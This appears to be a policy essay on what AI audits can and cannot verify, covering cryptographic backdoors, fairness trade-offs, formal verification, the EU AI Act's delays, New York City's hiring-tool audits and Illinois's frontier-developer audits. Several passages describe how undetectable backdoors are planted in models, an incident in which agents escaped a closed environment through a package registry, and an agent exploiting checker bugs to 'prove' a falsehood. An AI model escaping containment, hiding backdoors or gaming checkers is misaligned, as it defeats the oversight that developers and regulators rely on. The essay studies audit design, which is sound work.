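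The proof about self-modification is a serious problem for a system that continually rewrites itself without waiting for review. It is less of a problem for an audit of a particular version, because a law can require a new check before each major change, so nobody has to predict every future version. The argument about supervisors assumes that checking a system takes as much intelligence as building it. This is false for mathematical proofs, because a small, simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. Some safe programs may have no proof of safety within a given system of mathematics, but their developers may be able to write different programs that can be proved safe.

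### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a result about particular models that is more troubling for auditors. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company hides a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals.

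One way to build the backdoor is to add a checker for digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The checker tests whether one part of each application is a valid signature for another part, and if it is, overrides the model's decision. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so an auditor who can only submit applications and read decisions almost certainly won't find one that the rigged model and the honest model treat differently. This works with any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the checker but could not trigger it without the key.

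Even an auditor who has the weights and the training data would miss another version of the backdoor. Some training methods fix one layer of the network at random numbers drawn at the start. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but draws these numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Adding the matching key to an input then flips the network's answer. To distinguish the rigged numbers from honest ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids called lattices. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this, and they have built new encryption methods on that belief.

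For these networks, no amount of staff, time or access to the finished model would let an auditor rule out a backdoor, unless the cryptography fails. But the networks in the proof have a single hidden layer, whose random numbers stay fixed. Frontier models have many layers, and training adjusts their weights after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it would survive such training. They did prove that a developer can make the signature version survive, by rebuilding any network with one extra layer so that the usual kind of further training does not change the network.

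The limit also disappears if the auditor gets involved earlier. An auditor could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly so that no one controls the result. The developer could then prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed computation. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits a company that only rents out computing power better than one that designs the training, because a designer could build a weakness into the agreed training procedure.

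Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the original result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They planted backdoors in networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is fixed and random and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The rigged and honest networks are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor's key lets its holder find different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, where someone without the key can find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides.

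Other results show limits on what an attacker can do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who act only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so an auditor with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the auditor needs examples that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists usually has no such examples. The result also doesn't cover tampering with the weights or the random numbers.

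A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. An attacker who corrupts the answer for one pair of numbers gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

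The paper extends the idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow simple mathematical patterns, such as a straight-line relationship. The correct answers to a chatbot's users don't obviously follow any such pattern. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that if the attacker's trigger is random, defence is sometimes easier than learning the task from scratch, but is impossible for classes of models that can include deliberately scrambled programs. Large neural networks can in principle represent such programs. A legislature worried about backdoors would therefore do better to ask how the company trained the model than to ask an auditor to certify the finished weights.

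### Definitions that are missing or in conflict

The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee certain AI systems can "correctly interpret" their output. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the Act sets no threshold for a correct interpretation and no method for checking one. A company could technically comply by providing a picture that highlights the words or pixels the system supposedly relied on, even if the picture is misleading. Regulators can remove this limit by writing a better definition.

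Better drafting can't solve every problem of definition. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that three reasonable conditions for fairness almost always conflict. Suppose a hiring tool estimates each applicant's chance of succeeding in a job. The first condition, calibration, requires that a score mean the same in every group, so that in each group 80% of the people who score 80% succeed. The second requires that people who would succeed get the same average score in every group, and the third requires the same for people who would not.

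In this invented example, the tool gives every applicant a score of either 80% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would succeed | 500 | 320 |
| Applicants who score 80% | 500, of whom 400 would succeed | 200, of whom 160 would succeed |
| Applicants who score 20% | 500, of whom 100 would succeed | 800, of whom 160 would succeed |
| Average score of those who would succeed | 68% | 50% |
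| Average score of those who would not | 32% | 24% |

The tool is calibrated in both groups, but it gives the high score to 80% of the good applicants in group A and only half of those in group B. To raise group B's share to 80% without better information, the company would have to give the high score to 480 more group B applicants, most of whom would not succeed. Only about 38% of group B's high scorers would then succeed, so a score of 80% would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

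A little algebra shows that no cleverer adjustment would work. Let p be the share of a group that would succeed, s the average score of those who would, and f the average score of those who would not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals p, so

p = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives p = f / (1 − s + f). If s and f are the same in both groups, p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s is 1, f is 0, and the original equation holds for any p. Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that meeting all three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal values of p in the two groups or nearly perfect prediction.

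An auditor with data on who succeeded can easily measure all three. But they would still conflict however skilled the auditor was, and almost no real tool could satisfy a statute that required all three. Lawmakers have to make a value judgment about which to require. New York City's impact ratio is a different measure. In the example it would be 0.4, because 20% of group B and 50% of group A get the high score.

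### Safety and the use of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can determine whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, and the harmful part may be a link that the fraudster adds afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse, and concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, as email filters do.

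If they are right, even an auditor with perfect access can verify only a claim that names the product, its users and its safeguards. But some properties matter in almost every use. A hidden objective, for example, would carry over into every product built on the model, and an ability to break into well-defended networks would be a reason for caution regardless of the intended customers.

The argument is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and use the model in ways the developer never considered, so the developer cannot give the auditor a complete list of uses. The auditor can still assess what the model can do. But the amount of harm also depends on defences elsewhere, such as the security of the networks that someone might attack, and an audit of the developer will not reveal much about those.

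### Could the developer build something easier to check?

In response to Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, because nobody can reliably establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. They also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Programmers already accept similar restrictions. Some programming languages make them declare what kind of data each part of a program handles, and automatically reject any program that might confuse a number with text. This rules out some harmless programs but makes a whole class of errors impossible.

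OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows where such restrictions could help. The company had tested and validated the closed environment its agents worked in, but the agents got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access, by combining previously unknown flaws. Kang and Kim argue that a developer should design a system containing an agent so that it has a proof of safety before deployment. If the environment has only a few routes to the outside, an auditor can list them and check that each is guarded, which is a much smaller task than proving what the agents will try to do. The result still depends on whether the list matches the system the company runs.

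Restrictions like these involve trade-offs. Gumbau Mezquita describes each method of containing an AI as a sacrifice of some generality, speed or certainty. A legislature that requires a checkable design is therefore deciding how much usefulness to trade for assurance. That trade may well be acceptable for logs, closed environments and the random numbers used in training. But nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model whose own behaviour is easy to prove things about.

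### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. It works for small neural networks but not for frontier models.

A tiny invented network shows how the tools work. It takes a number x between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds them, so its output is always 1. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.1. Each neuron's output lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a simple tool calculates that the sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which is correct but not precise enough. The tool then splits the range of x in half. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, one neuron outputs at most 0.5 and the other at most 0.6, so the sum is at most 1.1. The same holds for the other half, which completes the proof for infinitely many inputs. In a large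 network, the imprecision builds up from layer to layer, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues applied more sophisticated methods to an experimental system for avoiding aircraft collisions, which consisted of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. They proved, for example, that one output always stays below a set threshold when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Each neuron could be on or off, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations per network, too many to check one by one. They also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Every known method for problems of this kind has a running time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

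*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects this and other hardness results, including a worse one for a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. But these results concern the worst case. The paper also lists a standard method for checking rules about sequences of events as extremely hard in the worst case, yet chip designers have used such methods for decades. Verification tools for neural networks have also improved greatly since 2017. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which has won several of the field's annual competitions, report that it can handle networks with millions of parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which compared how well tools scale and how fast they run on standard hardware.

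A model with 405 billion parameters is still about 40,000 times as large as a network with 10 million. The proofs are also narrow. A typical one shows that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's label for it, but not that the label is right or that the network will handle other pictures well.

AI is rapidly making proofs easier to find. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein reported that proving seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, correct had taken about 20 person-years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it a day later, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent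 Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No person could read such a proof, but nobody has to. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program checks it, and that programmers have written versions of this program in several languages, which are unlikely to share a mistake. Having several versions is necessary because a checker can itself contain errors. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's models helped to find several in Lean's checker in 2026, and one of OpenAI's agents found two ways to use one of them to "prove" a falsehood. Lean's developers have fixed these errors. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed the same division of labour for AI safety, in which a powerful AI finds the proof and people need to understand only the specification and the checker.

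The specification is the harder part. The Lean community certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as well as its proof, because a proof of the wrong statement would have been useless. Mathematicians had long agreed on what the hypothesis means, but nobody has written a comparable statement of "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon". It would have to define what counts as help in any text the model might produce, and if it missed some kind of help, the model could still be dangerous despite a correct proof. Kang and Kim add that the mathematical description must match the system in use, which no proof about the description can guarantee.

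More efficient proof methods also cannot help when the claim to be proved is false. Testers have found so many ways past existing safeguards that it would probably be false to claim a model never produces dangerous instructions. Formal verification of frontier models is therefore limited by the models' size, which may be a temporary obstacle, and by the difficulty of defining what to prove, which faster computers and better provers will not remove on their own.

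### The cost of each mistake

In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified several neural networks in a paper that also proved such verification is computationally hard. Someone who read only the hardness result could have concluded that neural networks were unverifiable. If a legislature mistakes a temporary limit for a principled one, people remain exposed to a risk that auditors could have learned to measure. The mistake also tends to perpetuate itself, because auditors and researchers have less reason to work on verifying a claim that the law doesn't require anyone to check.

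The opposite mistake is to treat a principled limit as temporary, which keeps an impossible duty in force while waiting for a method that will never exist. If the law required auditors to certify from the weights alone that a model had no backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described, honest auditors would always have to refuse, while less careful ones would sell worthless certificates. Waiting can also delay remedies that are already available, such as supervising the random numbers used in training or choosing one measure of fairness.

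The limit on detecting hidden objectives is hard to classify. Part of it may be temporary, because access to weights and data has helped auditors find objectives that researchers planted, and nobody has proved that objectives arising in ordinary training are undetectable. The backdoor proofs concern a developer who deliberately hides something. But part of the limit may be principled, because researchers lack an agreed definition of what it means for a model to have an objective. Seth and Sankarapu name findings over the next two to three years that would change their view of the audit gap, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden-objective failures before release without looking inside the model. A regulator could publish a similar list for any limit it cannot classify.

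The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. If a regulator funds research on a limit that turns out to be principled, it loses only the research budget, provided that the law has not blocked releases in the meantime. If it stops funding research on a limit that was temporary, the loss depends on the harm that nobody measured, and could be far larger. When a limit might conceal a catastrophic risk, this is a good reason to keep funding research on it, but not to write a law as though the research had already succeeded.

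## Narrowing or delaying the mandate

If auditors cannot yet verify a claim, the simplest response is to narrow the audit requirement or delay it. The European Union has done both with its AI Act. It limited outside checks of the riskiest AI systems partly because certifiers lacked experience, and in 2026 it postponed the rules for those systems because technical standards were late. New York City made similar choices on a smaller scale when it required bias audits of hiring software, and its law has been in force long enough for researchers to study the results.

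### Who checks high-risk AI in Europe

The AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan, as well as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and protect the system against attack. Before putting the system on the market, the company must also complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets these requirements.

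Some conformity assessments involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess other companies' products and has reported, or "notified", to the Commission. Manufacturers of medical devices already use notified bodies, and the EU's legislators thought it important to develop a role for them in AI too. But they limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and AI posed different kinds of risk, according to the European Commission's *Recital 125* page. Providers generally assess their own high-risk systems when the AI isn't part of a regulated product. The only exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition.

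A company that sells CV-sorting software will therefore do its own audit, and no outsider has to examine its training data or its estimate of the risks before the software starts rejecting applicants. The company still has to meet every requirement, and regulators can investigate it later, so this is not a cap in the strict sense.

Certifiers' inexperience is temporary, but the Act's approach could prolong it. Certifiers would learn to assess CV-sorting software by assessing it, but the Act does not require third-party assessment of such software. Assessing biometric systems and medical devices will give them some practice with AI, and part of that experience should carry over to other uses. Recital 125 does not specify how long the initial phase will last or how much experience certifiers need before it ends.

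For AI in regulated products, the amended Article 43 on EUR-Lex instead requires the manufacturer to use the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European organisations write at the Commission's request. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, for all the AI requirements. Missing standards could therefore increase demand for notified bodies.

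### Late standards and later deadlines

Harmonised standards also matter to companies that assess themselves, because the law presumes that a company following one complies with the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, a company and a regulator could disagree about how accurate the law requires an exam-scoring system to be.

The standards are very late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to deliver them by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management at AI providers, came out in October 2026. The others are still in development.

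By then the EU had given companies more time. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved what became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators wrote in Recital 2, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), that late standards and late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They added in Recital 40 that these delays could significantly raise the cost of applying the high-risk rules, and that keeping the original date did not justify that cost.

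| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring and credit | The provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, as the exception in Recital 125 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the product's own law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

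The postponement is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for products, but some systems will go unassessed for much longer. Under the Act's grace period, described in Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without further certification until it significantly changes the design. A company could release a CV-sorting program shortly before the cut-off and sell the same version for years. Most AI products change often, which limits this advantage, but the rule also gives providers a reason to avoid changes that count as significant.

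### Matching assessors to systems

A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI system for which an authority has designated it. Recital 43 of the new regulation introduces codes to define those kinds. One group of codes covers AI in regulated products, another covers biometric systems, and a third covers underlying technologies. Authorities can combine codes from the third group with the others. A body with expertise in face recognition might hold a biometric code and the code for the technology involved, but it could not use them to certify a surgical robot. The Commission can add or withdraw codes as technology and scientific knowledge change.

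A legislature could use the same idea instead of a cap. The codes limit each assessor to work it is competent to do but leave the requirements in place. If no assessor is competent to assess some type of system, nobody will hold the code for it, and the government will know where more training or research is needed. An approval scheme for auditors of frontier models could similarly separate tests of whether a model can help with hacking from tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. However, companies may have to wait for an assessor to qualify, and the codes are only as reliable as the authorities that grant them.

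The European Commission cited delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies as a reason for changes. Some member states had fallen behind in appointing the authorities that approve the assessors, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Before the original August 2026 deadline, the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first laboratory accredited under the Act, after the Dutch Accreditation Council approved it for biometric systems. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported this as official authorisation to carry out assessments. But accreditation attests to an assessor's competence, and according to Recital 43, a body must also be designated before it can assess systems under the Act. Counting accredited laboratories would therefore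 overstate how many can issue certificates.

The new regulation is meant to speed this up. Assessors can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. Bodies that already assess products may also temporarily assess the AI in them, if authorities have checked that these bodies meet certain requirements of the Act. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent reproduction of the regulation's recitals, describes this as an 18-month arrangement from 27 July 2026. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect.

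Under Recital 35, the Commission itself will assess systems that need third-party assessment and that the EU's AI Office supervises, so their providers won't have to wait for a notified body. The office supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission will need enough experts for this work, and Recital 29 calls on it to give the office adequate staff and money. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement.

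The rules on notified bodies apply to high-risk systems, not to frontier models as such. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but following one does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. A developer that follows the code could therefore still have to argue with the AI Office about whether it has done enough.

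### What the European delay costs

Until the new dates, only other laws protect people harmed by a high-risk system. The Commission says in its guide to the Act that existing legislation is insufficient for the specific problems of AI, such as the difficulty of finding out whether a hiring system treated an applicant unfairly. Rejected applicants will have to rely on those laws for another 16 months, or longer if the grace period covers the employer's software.

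The legislators answer in Recital 2 that the changes will ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection" the Act seeks. They also argue in Recital 40 that timely standards and guidance reduce the risk that member states will interpret the rules differently. This is a good argument about the eventual rules. A company that bought an expensive assessment in 2026 might have had to repeat it once the standards appeared, which small companies could least afford. But the argument does not address the harm that could happen before December 2027, and neither recital includes an estimate of that harm or of the savings that are supposed to justify it.

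The reasons also fit some of the postponed requirements better than others. A shortage of notified bodies is no reason to delay rules for CV-sorting software, because its provider does not need one. Missing standards are a better reason, but they matter less for some requirements, such as technical documentation, whose minimum contents the Act already lists. Legislators could have made companies start keeping that documentation in August 2026 and postponed only the requirements that depended most on standards. Companies would have struggled to document compliance with rules whose meaning was unsettled, but regulators would have had records of how companies designed and tested their systems.

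Delay can also weaken the pressure to prepare. The standards organisations and some governments were late, and the main consequence was more time for everyone. A company that had prepared for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that had not. The new dates are fixed, so unless legislators postpone the rules again, they will apply even if the remaining standards are not ready. But most of the standards were still unpublished little more than a year before the first new date, so companies could reasonably bet on another postponement.

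So far, the main obstacle in Europe has been a lack of standards, assessors and national authorities, all of which money and administrative effort can supply. Some standards may also need better science, such as a good test of whether people correctly interpret an AI system's output.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test of narrowing an audit, because its audit is simple arithmetic. An employer that uses certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. During the delays before enforcement, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held two public hearings and revised its proposed rule after each, according to CIO Dive. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

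The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratios are 1 for men and 0.8 for women. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that employers don't have to act on the result.

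If a tool gives candidates scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women. The ratio for the employer's actual decision is 0.25, although the auditor did what the law required.

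Missing data can matter just as much because the audit leaves out applicants whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex also applied in the first example. The table shows how much the ratio for women could change if all 50 were women and the men's selection rate stayed at 50%.

| Treatment of the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
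|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40 of 100, or 40% | 0.80 |
| All were women and none advanced | 40 of 150, or 27% | 0.53 |
| All were women and all advanced | 90 of 150, or 60% | 1.20 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits. They collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found that 83% lacked sex or race data for some applicants. On the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. The second assumption is more realistic, but readers of the audits cannot tell how accurate it is.

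Even this simple measure did not produce consistent audits. The city's definition compares every group with the most selected one, so no impact ratio can be greater than 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used as the basis for comparison. About one in six audit reports used test data instead of data from real candidates, and some auditors filled in the scores with random numbers, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

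The law also leaves out age and disability, and an impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees. Still, the city gained a small market of auditors and some public evidence. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers might otherwise have kept those results private.

### Employers that published nothing

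*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

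The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Employers had a financial reason to stay silent, because fines for a violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The study doesn't show how many did so for that reason.

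Some employers may also have been waiting for an auditor, since the industry was new. This matters for any law that excuses companies when they can't find a qualified auditor. In New York, outsiders can't tell an employer that searched and failed from one that never looked. A law on frontier models could avoid this by requiring a developer that claims such an excuse to tell the regulator which auditors it approached and why they declined. Regulators would then also learn what kinds of auditor were missing.

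The city did little to find out who was complying. The state comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. But the law's specific publication rules did let the comptroller repeat the department's review and see how much it had missed.

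The department acknowledged that it had little technical expertise, but it didn't consistently use the help available from the city's technology office, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In September 2026 its commissioner announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports. The division will also help build cases about other matters, such as underpaid delivery workers, so it will spend only part of its time on Local Law 144.

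Anyone can calculate an impact ratio from complete data, so none of these failures came from a lack of scientific methods. Employers often lacked the data. *Null Compliance* reports that most of them lease their tools from vendors, so neither they nor their auditors usually see the training data or how the tool works. The regulator lacked expertise and a reliable way to receive complaints. These failures are strong evidence that limiting an audit to a verifiable claim does not ensure that anyone will verify it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the regulator in a standard format and that the regulator publish them all in one place. That would make audits much easier to find and compare, but employers could still decide that the law did not apply to their tools.

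Other states have since regulated hiring tools without requiring audits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, drew on New York City's but requires employers to notify applicants and employees about the tools rather than audit them. Courts and officials may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone brings a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory. These laws avoid weak audits, but applicants who suspect discrimination may have less evidence to support a claim.

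New York State strengthened its discrimination law in December 2025 by expressly allowing claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend it. Employers now take a greater legal risk if they keep using a tool after an audit has shown a low impact ratio, or if they use a biased tool without checking it. The change gives them more reason to commission an audit, but also a reason to keep a bad result private. Legislators could make employers less likely to hide bad results by giving some protection from liability to those that publish an audit and correct the problem. When *Null Compliance* appeared, no federal agency had offered such protection for audits under state or local laws.

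## Auditing the developer's controls instead of the model

If a legislature doubts that auditors can test a model, it can have them audit the company instead. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its safety procedures, such as testing every model before release and restricting who can copy the weights. Illinois will require such audits from 2028. California has passed rules on who may sell these audits, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

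### How a controls audit works

A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a particular failure. In a shop, one employee might count the cash while another compares the total with the till's record. Accountants have audited such controls for decades, and their usual steps also work for an AI developer's controls.

Suppose a developer requires its safety team to test each new version of its model for dangerous abilities, and its head of safety to approve the results, before employees or customers can use that version. An auditor of this control first identifies who carries out each part, when, and what record it leaves. It helps to follow one release from the engineer's request to the approval, because employees may describe the written procedure when they actually do something else.

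The auditor then tests the control's design by asking whether it would prevent the failure if everyone obeyed it. The control could still fail if the rule exempts "minor updates" without defining them, or if it requires tests but doesn't specify which results would stop a release. It could also fail if the head of safety reports to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date.

If the design is sound, the auditor checks a sample of cases to see whether the developer followed it. Suppose the developer changed its models 400 times last year. The auditor picks 59 changes at random and checks that the tests ran on the right version, finished before anyone used it, and received the head of safety's approval. The auditor can also repeat a few tests to see whether the results match the log. If all 59 changes are in order, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer skipped the procedure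 for less than 5% of changes, because at a 5% rate the chance of 59 clean results would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. One violation in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 8%.

This uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three for testing models, but a controls audit needs far fewer trials because a developer makes only a few hundred changes a year. If six of those changes are major releases, the auditor can check all six.

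The result depends on the log of changes being complete. An engineer who skips the tests may also leave the release out of the log, so the auditor should compare it with a separate record, such as the versions that the company's servers loaded. Some controls leave no records to sample. If a developer has never had to shut down a model in an emergency, for example, the auditor can ask for a drill.

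Finally, the auditor reports the failures, their causes and how serious they are. An executive overruling the safety team once may be more serious than an employee filing ten forms late. California's new law on auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the report to suggest measures for each deficiency where appropriate. The auditor must also disclose anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access.

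### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model was.

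The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover bias or privacy.

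From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The company must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

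Legislators moved the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditor's qualifications and the audit's contents after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others, according to Capitol News Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. The rest of the act takes effect in January 2027. Levi and colleagues note that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

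The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act containing these duties. The report must describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for those controls have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest and name the people who did the work. The act does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work.

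Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for planning an audit and gathering evidence, but there is little agreement on how to audit a frontier developer. Auditors must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

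The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act doesn't mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that checking the company's test results requires rerunning some of the tests, but a developer could reply that the logs are enough.

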